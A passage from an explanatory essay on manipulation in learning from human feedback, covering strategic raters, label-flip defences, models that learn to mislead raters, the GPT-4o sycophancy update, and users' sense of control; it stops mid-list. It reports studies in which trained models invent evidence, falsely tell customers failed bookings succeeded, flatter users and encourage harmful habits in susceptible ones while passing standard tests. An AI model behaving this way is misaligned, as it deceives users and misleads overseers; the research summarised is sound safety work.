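A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences lack this property. In one of their examples, applied here to a chatbot's hospital summaries, rater 1 cares only about detail and rater 2 only about friendliness. The chatbot can adopt a balanced style, with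 half a point each for detail and friendliness, or a detailed style, with three quarters of a point for detail and none for friendliness.

| | Balanced style | Detailed style |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2, honest | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Rater 1, pretending to dislike friendliness | 0 | 0.75 |
| New total | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Rater 1's lie cancels out rater 2's preference, and the chatbot adopts the detailed style. Rater 1 gains 0.25 and rater 2 loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, one strategic rater can destroy nearly all of the benefit to the group.

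Their central result is that full protection against manipulation can also sharply reduce the benefit to raters. With k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit in the worst case. The proof relies on a theorem from voting theory, which says that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options, and either rule can be terrible for everyone else.

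They therefore propose a method that leaves a small incentive to lie:

1. Estimate each rater's reward from that rater's own comparisons, as a weight on each feature of an answer.
2. Work out the range of weights that would fit those comparisons reasonably well.
3. Take the median weight across raters, separately for each feature.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those ranges.

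If d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve it. Leaving aside some constants, the loss compared with the best policy is at most about

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n)

More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. If the number of raters doubles, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same. The guarantees also assume that the policy can set every feature independently. Hospital summaries don't meet this assumption, because adding detail makes them longer. Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test any of this on real raters.

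*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also settles for a weaker guarantee. It describes strict strategyproofness as too restrictive and instead limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. Whether someone benefits from lying depends on the procedure as well as on the people. In *The Alignment Game* (2025), a mathematical model in which two parties repeatedly select a system's outputs, neither party gains by lying about its preferences.

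### What the protection costs on real preferences

Worst cases can be far from typical ones. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) used choices that real people had made to estimate how much is lost. They used a rule called random dictatorship, which picks a person at random for each question and answers as that person would. People gain nothing by lying under this rule, because their report matters only when the rule picks them, and then they want their true preference followed. They prove that a single model can match the rule's average results as closely as a developer likes.

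| Choices about | Benefit lost compared with the best policy |
|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% |
| Whom a car should spare in a crash | 41.8% |

The loss was smallest where people agreed most. For chatbot answers, using data from 2,387 annotators, it was about a quarter of the benefit, which is large but far from the worst case. The loss is measured against the best policy we could choose if we knew everyone's honest preferences, and the calculation assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. Whether the protection is worth this loss depends on how much people would lie without it, which we can't tell from these data.

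Ordinary RLHF may need less protection than the table of two raters suggests. A rater can exaggerate a score by reporting a 7 as a 10, but can't exaggerate in a single comparison. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that training on everyone's pooled comparisons is strategyproof under three conditions. Raters must always choose the answer they like better, people must ask the deployed model the same mix of questions as in training, and the model must pick answers with the probabilities that the fitted scores imply. The last condition is the least realistic, since developers usually train the policy to favour the highest-scoring answers. Raters can also exaggerate through repeated comparisons if a method estimates a separate reward for each rater, as the methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues criticise do. Someone who chooses the more detailed answer every time then appears to care very strongly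 about detail.

Developers can also reward honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older payment schemes that encourage honest opinions even when nobody can check the right answer. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes adjusting each rater's weight over time so that honest raters end up with more influence or money. These incentives suit paid workers, but they would do little to stop a drug company that stands to earn more from a biased chatbot than any rater could earn from honesty.

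### Whether requiring reasons would help

Asking raters to explain their choices can be useful because developers can check the reasons. If someone prefers a summary "because it tells the patient to stop the aspirin" and the summary never mentions aspirin, a developer can discard the vote. Developers can also compare reasons. A rater who demands brevity in one letter and detail in a similar one may have an unstated motive, as may fifty accounts that submit almost the same sentence. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) proposes richer feedback as one defence, though mainly to distinguish groups with different preferences.

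One objection is that a reason gives a manipulator more influence per message than a vote, because it specifies a criterion for the reward model to apply to every summary. Another is that a language model can write a thousand different, plausible reasons in minutes, so the effort of writing them no longer deters manipulators.

The experiments described earlier support parts of both arguments, but they used honest feedback. Peng and colleagues' method turns one reason into many comparisons, so a false reason could presumably do as much harm as a true one does good. The machine-written rationales of Just and colleagues suggest that it is easy to generate reasons for a chosen verdict. GPT-5 mini needed a trusted human text to grade critiques reliably, and a developer checking a stranger's reason has no such text. The experiments and proofs on manipulation described above used votes, comparisons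 or reported preferences, so they don't show whether requiring reasons would make manipulation harder or easier.

A dishonest vote can also come with a true reason. Someone working for a drug company could vote for summaries that leave out side effects and explain, correctly, that they are shorter. The nurse who exaggerates may also be sincere in saying "this one is too long" and overstate only the strength of the complaint. When users are unknown, it is safer to use reasons to reject votes that fail a check, and not to give a vote extra weight because it came with a reason.

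### Defences

If the number of manipulated examples matters more than their share, the obvious defence is to limit how much feedback any one person can give on a subject. This makes manipulation harder but doesn't prevent it, because people can open more accounts. The limit also conflicts with the median method above, which needs many comparisons from each rater. A developer could resolve this conflict by accepting all of a person's feedback but capping its total weight.

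Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a more precise limit on how much the rest of the group may lose when the system accommodates one participant. It is hard to apply because one person's effect on others is hard to measure. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated these effects twice for chatbot answers, using a different half of each annotator's data each time, and the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39.

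Robust training can limit the damage without identifying the manipulator. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who reverses up to K of the N comparisons in a dataset. In the simplified policies they analyse, reversing a comparison shifts its training gradient by

β · (features of the preferred answer − features of the rejected answer)

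Reversing a comparison shifts the gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on which answer won, so a developer can calculate the shift before training, even if someone has already reversed the comparison. One version of the defence removes the K comparisons with the largest possible shifts from the full set of N, and a milder version gives them less weight. After removal, up to K reversals can shift the average gradient by at most K · δ / (N − K), where δ is the largest possible shift among the remaining comparisons.

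The defence also removes honest comparisons, specifically those where the two answers differ most. These may be the most informative, such as a comparison between a summary with a vital warning and one without it. Removing them biases training even if nobody has attacked. The guarantee holds only if the developer guesses a high enough K, and it covers only reversed comparisons, whereas the user in Hillel and colleagues' experiments created new examples.

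Most of these defences need a record of who gave each piece of feedback. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is, which is straightforward with the MultiPref dataset because it identifies its annotators. The HelpSteer2 dataset does not, so the researchers had to use a stand-in for annotator identity, which may make the estimates less accurate.

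*Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that developers can't rely on contracts or on test questions with known answers when users are anonymous. It proposes using known differences in quality between models to decide whose comparisons to trust. But someone who votes honestly on everything except one company's drug would look reliable by almost any such measure. Recording the prompt helps because developers can then ignore votes on statements that the user told the model to make.

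Tests before release have to look for specific changes. General benchmarks missed the manipulation in Hillel and colleagues' experiments, and a reward model's accuracy is also a poor sign of manipulation. Wu found that the correlation between a reward model's scores and the length of the answers was a somewhat better warning sign. It rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were reversed. But those reversals were random, and a manipulator who targets one subject might leave the correlation unchanged.

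A more direct test is to ask the old and new models the same questions on subjects that attracted unusual numbers of votes, and investigate any differences in their answers. The questions should take several forms, since open questions alone would have revealed almost nothing about the fictional animal. For code, an automatic scanner can look for known security flaws. If the new model fails a test and the developer has kept records of where the feedback came from, they can delete the suspect votes and retrain from the previous version.

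## AI systems that influence the feedback they learn from

Feedback that the chatbot has shaped is harder to clean up than manipulated votes. If its summaries play down side effects, patients may approve of the summaries because they don't know what is missing. After a year of such summaries, they may no longer expect to read about side effects. Their feedback is sincere, but it partly reflects what the earlier summaries led them to expect.

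### What "bidirectional" can mean

Researchers often call the relationship between people and AI systems bidirectional, and the word has at least three meanings. It can mean only that information passes both ways in a conversation, which need not have a lasting effect on either side. For example, a nurse asks a chatbot for a shorter summary, and the chatbot asks which details the patient can do without.

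People and systems can also adapt to each other over time. For example, nurses who use a chatbot to summarise letters learn which ones it summarises badly and check those more carefully, while developers retrain the chatbot on the nurses' corrections.

Finally, it can describe a two-way feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the feedback that later trains it. This meaning matters most for RLHF, which treats feedback as a measurement of what people want, because the system changes the measurement it learns from. Kongsilp's shopping models also compounded their own errors, but they were not in a two-way loop because their simulated customers never changed.

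Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, use "bidirectional" to mean that people and AI systems adapt to each other. They screened 34,213 publications from January 2019 to January 2024, kept 411, and sorted them into two directions. "Align AI to humans", which includes RLHF, covers which values people want systems to follow, how people express them, and how developers build them in. "Align humans to AI" covers how people learn to understand and criticise AI systems, and how individuals and society change their behaviour in response. Much of the research in this second direction, such as courses in AI literacy and audits of deployed systems, would make people harder to mislead, although the name suggests people giving way to machines.

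The framework's recommendations address three challenges, from the near term to the long term:

- To specify values better, designers should build interfaces that draw out what people find hard to state, and use democratic methods to combine the results.
- To keep up with change, developers should update systems as values shift, give people tools to check outputs, and study how AI use alters behaviour.
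- To keep adaptation safe, developers should build systems that people can interrupt, and train people to supervise them with realistic exercises and live monitoring.

No one has tested these research proposals together. One of them, from Shen and colleagues, is to forecast how people's values will evolve and prepare systems in advance. Those preparations could themselves change people's values. For example, if a developer predicts that patients will lose interest in side effects and trains the chatbot to leave them out, the omission may cause patients to lose interest.

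### Agreement does not show who moved

A simple example with invented numbers shows why such a loop is hard to detect. A user's view starts at 0 on a line, and a system's view starts at 1. In each round, the user moves a tenth of the way towards the system, and the system moves three tenths of the way towards the user.

| Round | User | System | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
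| 2 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Eventually | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The gap shrinks by 40% each round, and the user makes a quarter of the total movement. In general, if the user closes a fraction a of the gap each round and the system closes a fraction b, they meet at a / (a + b). If the two rates were swapped, they would meet at 0.75, and the user would have moved more than the system. Both cases end in perfect agreement, and even the meeting point is little evidence of how far each side moved, because a user who started at 0.2 and a system that started at 0.4 would also meet at 0.25 with the original rates.

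A dataset of comparisons isn't enough to tell whether the system adapted to the user's view or the user's view shifted toward the system's. The developer also needs to know what the user thought before the first round of feedback, and needs a comparison group that doesn't use the system, since people change their minds anyway.

In this model, nobody is trying to change anyone. Training on approval adds an incentive to do so, because it rewards anything that raises approval. A chatbot can earn more approval by giving people what they want, telling them what they want to hear, or changing what they notice and believe.

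### Raters who approve more and judge worse

Two experiments in 2024 tested whether this pressure produces harmful influence. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used real raters. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. They saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice and its argument for it. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The researchers had the right answers, so they could measure how accurately the raters judged the model before and after RLHF.

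They trained the question-answering model in two ways, each using a different reward model. One reward model learned from people's verdicts on this kind of argument. The other was a general reward model that learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in raters' approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
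| Raters' error rate, before and after (%) | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after (%) | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models' accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the raters became less accurate than chance. Their errors rose by more than their approval did, so they must also have rejected more correct answers. The model trained with that reward made people both more likely to approve answers and worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

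The raters were making an effort. They earned more for correct verdicts, and the programmers among them spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs. But those outputs contained more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers than the untrained model's. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test that the raters wrote. One such program passed only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent but failed the rater's first test.

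When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true answers instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that flawed feedback caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. No one had asked the models trained on flawed feedback to deceive people. A detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model with deliberately planted bad behaviour did little better than chance on them.

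The experiment covers only part of a two-way loop, because nobody trained another model on the misled raters' verdicts. The programming model also learned from a substitute for human feedback, a reward for passing the two easiest tests. The correlation between this reward and raters' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between different raters' verdicts (0.63). Raters also had only three minutes to check a passage of about 5,000 tokens, so they had to rely on the argument. People with more time might do better, though many people who rate chatbots online spend less than that.

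### Finding the users who can be influenced

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the loop for several rounds, but with users simulated by language models. In each round, Llama 3 8B talked to these users, who gave its answers a thumbs up or down. The researchers then trained it on those ratings with KTO, which Hillel and colleagues also used, and ran the next round with the new version.

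The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, it learned to tell the customer that the booking had succeeded, since the customer couldn't see the error. When users asked about politics, it agreed with them however extreme their views were. Agreement or flattery at the expense of honesty is called sycophancy. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and would rate the rest of the conversation more highly if they tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks, which raised its ratings by changing what users did.

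Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so the researchers also tested a therapy setting in which only 2 per cent of users would do so. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged their harmful wishes, but gave everyone else sensible advice.

Suppose 2 per cent of users are susceptible, and a harmful answer gains 1 point of reward from a susceptible user and loses 1 from anybody else. Giving such answers to everyone would lose 0.96 points per user on average. Giving them only to susceptible users would gain 0.02, so training favours a model that can tell users apart. This behaviour would also be easy to miss, because a random sample of 100 conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of including no susceptible user.

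Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after this training. The two remedies that Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective:

- They mixed in ordinary safety data, in some runs as much as 75 per cent of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.
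- They had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking setting it stopped the lies, but the model began to talk customers out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The simulated users are the experiment's main weakness. The researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour, and they describe the setting with risky choices as unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training does if such users exist, but not how common they are. It also suggests a difference between paid raters and users. A model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A user's messages reveal something about the user, so the model can also learn tricks that work on particular kinds of people.

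### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Both experiments used models that are small by current standards. A similar problem appeared in 2025 in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began rolling out an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 24 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

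The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, more recent data, and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Training can come to favour flattery without anyone intending it, as an example with invented scores shows. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.88 to 0.66. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.70. Only the weights have changed, and users' ratings still carry useful information about other faults.

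The checks before release did not stop the update. The new version did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The trial partly repeated the mistake in training. If people's approval of flattery had distorted the reward, asking more people whether they approved was unlikely to expose the problem.

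OpenAI's accounts leave the role of the thumbs data uncertain. The earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company already used thumbs ratings to teach its models, and attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. The later account calls the thumbs-based reward an addition in this update. Both could be true if the company had previously used the ratings in some other way. OpenAI published no comparison of the model with and without the new reward, and described its diagnosis as an early assessment.

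The case is good evidence that training can make a deployed model more sycophantic, and that its developer can miss this because users approve of the answers. It is weaker evidence of a feedback loop in which the model also changes the users whose feedback trains it, because OpenAI didn't report whether the flattery changed what users believed or how they rated later answers, and it withdrew the update within days.

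Its remedies included testing for sycophancy, allowing a release to be blocked over a model's behaviour even when its metrics look good, and giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Blocking the release because of testers' doubts would have helped here. It is less clear that long-term satisfaction is a safer target, because a system can also raise it by changing what satisfies people.

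### Helping raters find mistakes

If raters approve wrong answers because they can't spot the errors, a developer can help them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained language models at OpenAI to write critiques of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". Most of that data wasn't code, so the critics' skill carried over to tasks they had not been trained on.

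The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead people into mistakes they would not have made alone. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. So people can filter out some of a critic's false claims, at least for code, where they can often check whether a bug is real.

This kind of help still changes what the feedback measures. Suppose the nurse reads a critique that calls summary A too formal but doesn't mention the dose. The nurse may spend the available time on tone and not check the dose. If five nurses read the same critique, they may all make this mistake, and averaging their feedback won't remove it. Most of Wu's annotators defended answers they had rejected and didn't report that the answers had been swapped, which suggests that people can readily build on whatever they are shown.

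Training the critic on human approval also brings back the problem the critic was meant to solve, because it can earn approval by inventing a plausible bug, just as the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment earned approval with invented evidence. The number of real bugs the critics found is therefore better evidence that they work than the 63 per cent preference. Wen and colleagues also point out that most research on assisting raters had not tested its methods on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matter most here.

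A developer can measure how far the critic steers people by recording the nurse's verdict before and after showing the critique. If the nurse changes a verdict, a second nurse who hasn't seen the critique can check the letter. The critic is informing people if most changes turn out to be right, but only persuading them if the changes are no better than chance. The developer could also plant false critiques for a few summaries and count how many nurses accept them.

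### Training people to fit the algorithm

Developers can also influence raters on purpose, to make their feedback easier to learn from. Every method of learning from comparisons assumes some rule for how people choose. If people follow a different rule, the reward model will learn the wrong preferences from their choices.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), using short clips of a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. One rule for judging clips, partial return, adds up the points within the clip. Another, regret, measures how far the clip falls short of the best possible play.

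Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal, so the best total is 50 − 6 = 44. In clip A, the vehicle makes three moves away from the goal, with a coin at the end. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the goal.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the clip (partial return) | −2 | −3 |
| Best possible points afterwards | 41 | 47 |
| Best possible total | 39 | 44 |
| Regret (44 minus that total) | 5 | 0 |
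| Probability of choosing this clip, by partial return | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Probability of choosing this clip, by regret | 0.007 | 0.993 |

A sensible person would probably choose clip B because it shows better driving. An algorithm that assumes people judge clips by partial return would treat that choice as evidence that coins are bad, and so learn something false about what the person wants.

A third rule, change in expected return, judges a clip by the points earned during it plus the points expected afterwards. It differs from regret only when chance is involved. If a vehicle enters a tunnel that might lead to disaster and by luck comes out next to the goal, the clip scores well under this rule but poorly under regret, because entering the tunnel was a bad decision.

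The researchers tried three ways of bringing people's choices closer to a chosen rule:

- They showed people the partial return or regret of each clip. People then followed the rule closely, but this works only when the researchers already know the reward, so it is a proof of concept.
- They taught people the rule beforehand. This also worked well in the original task. When people had to apply what they had learned in a new one, their choices did not conform to one of the rules at all, perhaps because the task was too tiring.
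- They changed only the wording of the question. This helped, but the effect was significant only for some rules in some settings.

Rewording the question takes little effort and is the easiest of these methods to use with a chatbot. The benefit for chatbots may be small for now. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most RLHF for language models uses judgments of single answers, where the rules are largely the same. They expect the difference to matter more for long tasks with many steps.

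They intend to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. In an experiment with a known reward, researchers can check whether people's choices match that reward better after the training. Nobody knows the true reward for a hospital letter, so a developer who trains nurses to focus on completeness can't easily tell whether the nurses now report their own views more accurately or have adopted the developer's.

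People also change their feedback without any training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and colleagues (2024, 2025), which found that annotators often answer differently when they believe their answers will shape a learning system. Sometimes they override their own judgement to teach it the norms they think it should have. A developer might want this, but it means the same person can give different answers as a user and as a teacher. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite D'Alonzo and colleagues (2026), who treat collecting preferences as survey design, where answers partly reflect wording and setting.

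### Which preferences should count

The examples so far have had a right answer, such as whether a program works or which clip earns more points. When a system changes what people want, it may be unclear what serving them well means.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Months later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. The assistant can follow her earlier request or her new one. If it has spent those months soothing her worries about her health because that kept her satisfied, she may now be happy with a result that would have horrified her when she made the first request.

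The paper sets this out mathematically. In standard reinforcement learning, one reward function scores every action. Here the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can change. A common training objective adds up the reward as the person judges it at each moment:

total = Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action, and θₜ is the person's state of mind at that step.

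In another of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and gives it a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist. He then gives each later one a reward of 100, so the running total is −100, then 0, then 100. Over three or more steps, converting him earns the most reward. This happens without any error in the feedback, since Bob's ratings are sincere throughout.

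Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgement they use.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock people into old views |
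| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often permits almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | Preferences that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose them |
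| Unambiguous desirability | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

They see ordinary RLHF for language models as close to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Using people's initial preferences instead can fail in two ways. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the developer learns his preferences, the system will keep him believing them, even if he later starts to doubt them. The objective can also push someone away from the preferences it is meant to serve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to become one, and he will then hate his life as a poet.

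Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, but it will choose clickbait, which pleases people immediately and disappoints them later. A system that looks further ahead will avoid clickbait but may have reason to convert Bob. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction should therefore help more against flattery that users come to resent than against flattery they come to like.

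### Teaching, or a reason to manipulate

Much of the earlier research that Carroll and colleagues review aims to remove any incentive for a system to influence the people who judge it. The argument is that good influence can't be distinguished from bad during training. Suppose a patient dislikes reading about side effects, but a chatbot keeps explaining them until the patient wants the details and rates them highly. The rewards could be exactly the same as Bob's, −100 at first and 100 afterwards, even though most people would call the patient's case teaching and Bob's manipulation. The argument is stronger because companies often profit from engagement that does their users no good, and because filtering out one form of deception in the booking experiment led to a subtler one.

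The opposing view is that some systems are useful because they change people. A tutor or therapy chatbot that left its users' interests and beliefs unchanged would have failed. Forbidding influence also favours whatever people would have come to believe without the system, however they came to believe it. Unambiguous desirability is meant to satisfy both sides by allowing influence only if the person would judge the policy at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences they might come to have. In Bob's case, it allows only inaction.

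The two views conflict less if a developer allows a system to influence people but doesn't reward it for their approval. For example, a developer can train a mathematics tutor on its students' results in an independent test. The tutor still has an incentive to change the students, but only by improving their mathematics, not by flattering them. The hospital could likewise reward its chatbot when patients can state the correct dose a week later, whether or not they enjoyed the summary. When approval is the only available measure, the case for removing the incentive to influence people is much stronger, because the system gains as much from lowering people's standards as from meeting them.

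Tests like these work for knowledge and skills, but they can't determine whether someone should care more about their health, their poetry or their peace of mind. For questions like these, a developer could ask people beforehand which changes in themselves they would welcome. Carroll and colleagues note that their mathematics can't express such preferences directly, and think it would be useful if it could. But Alice did say beforehand what she wanted, and then asked the assistant to forget it. A developer can't tell from her first request whether she has since reconsidered or been worn down.

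## What it takes for users to control what a system learns

Alice could at least tell that her assistant was following her requests. Someone who clicks thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer usually gets no sign of whether the developer will train on the click, add it to a monthly count or ignore it.

A user controls what a system learns if changing their feedback would change what it learns in roughly the way they intended. Their sense of control is their belief that their feedback changes the system, and this belief can be too strong or too weak. One patient may complain every week about long summaries and assume that the chatbot is learning from the complaints, although nobody uses them for training. Another may click thumbs-down without much thought and never find out that the click helped change everyone's summaries.

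### How easily people believe that a system is learning

A setting that does nothing can still make people feel in control. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a Twitter feed with a "popularity" slider that put the posts in random order. On a seven-point scale, people were about one point more satisfied with the fake slider than with no slider.

A later study, *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller effect. It had 762 American adults browse a feed for a minute with either no setting, a working popularity slider, a fake slider, or a button that only swapped the first two threads. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on the same scale. Fewer than a third of the people who had a setting used it, and using the fake slider raised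 the estimated chance of feeling in control only from 8 to 12 per cent. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the original slider may have been useful by accident. That feed showed ten posts at a time, so moving even a fake slider brought up new ones.

Similarly, *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* found in 17 experiments with 10,825 people that having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually improved their chances.

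People seem more likely to believe that they influence a system, or that it is improving, when it is supposed to learn. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, asked people to imagine using a classifier to sort their boss's emails into hockey and baseball. In each of two experiments, 180 participants reviewed the classifier's predictions for 20 emails. Half saw an explanation that highlighted the three most influential words. A third gave the classifier no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected its predictions, and a third told it which three words mattered. The researchers told everyone who gave feedback that the classifier would learn from it after the 20 emails.

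They then asked participants how the classifier would now label an email it had mislabelled. The table gives the share who expected the right label in the first experiment, where the classifier was about 76 per cent accurate.

| | No feedback | Confirmed or corrected labels | Chose important words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 63% | 80% | 90% |
| Explanation | 43% | 86% | 73% |

Fifty-three per cent of the people who had given no feedback expected the classifier to correct itself, and only 13 per cent pointed out that it had nothing to learn from. Some wrote that such programs learn from their mistakes or get better with use. The study's design may have encouraged this belief, because every participant told the researchers the right label for each email. Some may have assumed that the classifier would learn from those labels.

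The feedback would have improved the classifier. When the researchers trained the classifier on it afterwards, average accuracy rose from 76.5 to 83.6 per cent with corrected labels and to 86.2 per cent with important words. But the classifier had originally learned from only 16 emails, so 20 more could make a large difference. A chatbot user's rating may be one of millions, so it would probably have much less effect.

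*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments in which nothing participants did changed the system. In the first, 107 people reviewed 90 photographs in which a face detector had supposedly marked the faces. The researchers told some of them that the detector would update between rounds, and added a 45-second pause to make this believable. On average, these people slightly agreed with the statement "The system correctly uses my feedback" (4.7 out of 7).

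Participants were also poor at judging whether the system had improved. Its accuracy was 80 per cent in every round of all three experiments. In the face experiment, people's estimates of its accuracy fell from the first round to the last. In the other two, 144 and 94 people reviewed a classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and their estimates rose, even among those who had given no feedback. A user's impression that a chatbot has improved is therefore weak evidence that it learned anything from them.

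### Trust and frustration

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether giving feedback makes people trust a system more. With the weaker email classifier, Smith-Renner and colleagues found that feedback increased trust and reduced frustration, while explanations did the opposite. Participants' comments suggest that the explanations frustrated them mainly by showing how poor the classifier was. People were less frustrated overall with a better classifier (94 per cent accurate), but they trusted it less when they had to choose important words without seeing an explanation than when they had neither the task nor an explanation.

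Honeycutt's group reported the opposite effect in an earlier study, *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020). Giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the system improved. The 2026 paper's abstract repeats this claim for tasks with a right answer, but the paper's face experiment gives it little support. The difference in trust was not significant, the difference in perceived accuracy was borderline, and part of the data came from the 2020 study. People who had to redraw the boxes did judge that the detector had changed for the worse, compared with people who only marked it right or wrong.

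In the text experiments, feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues think this is because there is no single right answer about which words matter most in a passage. This explanation is plausible, but the text experiments also used different material, fewer items and a different way of giving feedback.

Both sets of findings could be true. In the first email experiment, compared with people who gave no feedback, people who chose important words thought the classifier was less accurate at that point but expected it to improve more. Correcting a system draws people's attention to its mistakes and gives them a reason to expect fewer in future. How much they trust it may depend on which effect is stronger. Trust is a poor measure of control because it can rise when the developer ignores the feedback and fall when the feedback works.

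These experiments used feeds and simple classifiers. A chatbot might give users a stronger sense of control, because it usually follows a correction for the rest of the conversation and may say that it will remember it. Neither behavior shows that the correction will affect the next conversation, let alone the training of the next model.

### Five conditions for meaningful control

If a sense of control is unreliable, users need some other way to judge whether they have it. Meaningful control seems to require five things:

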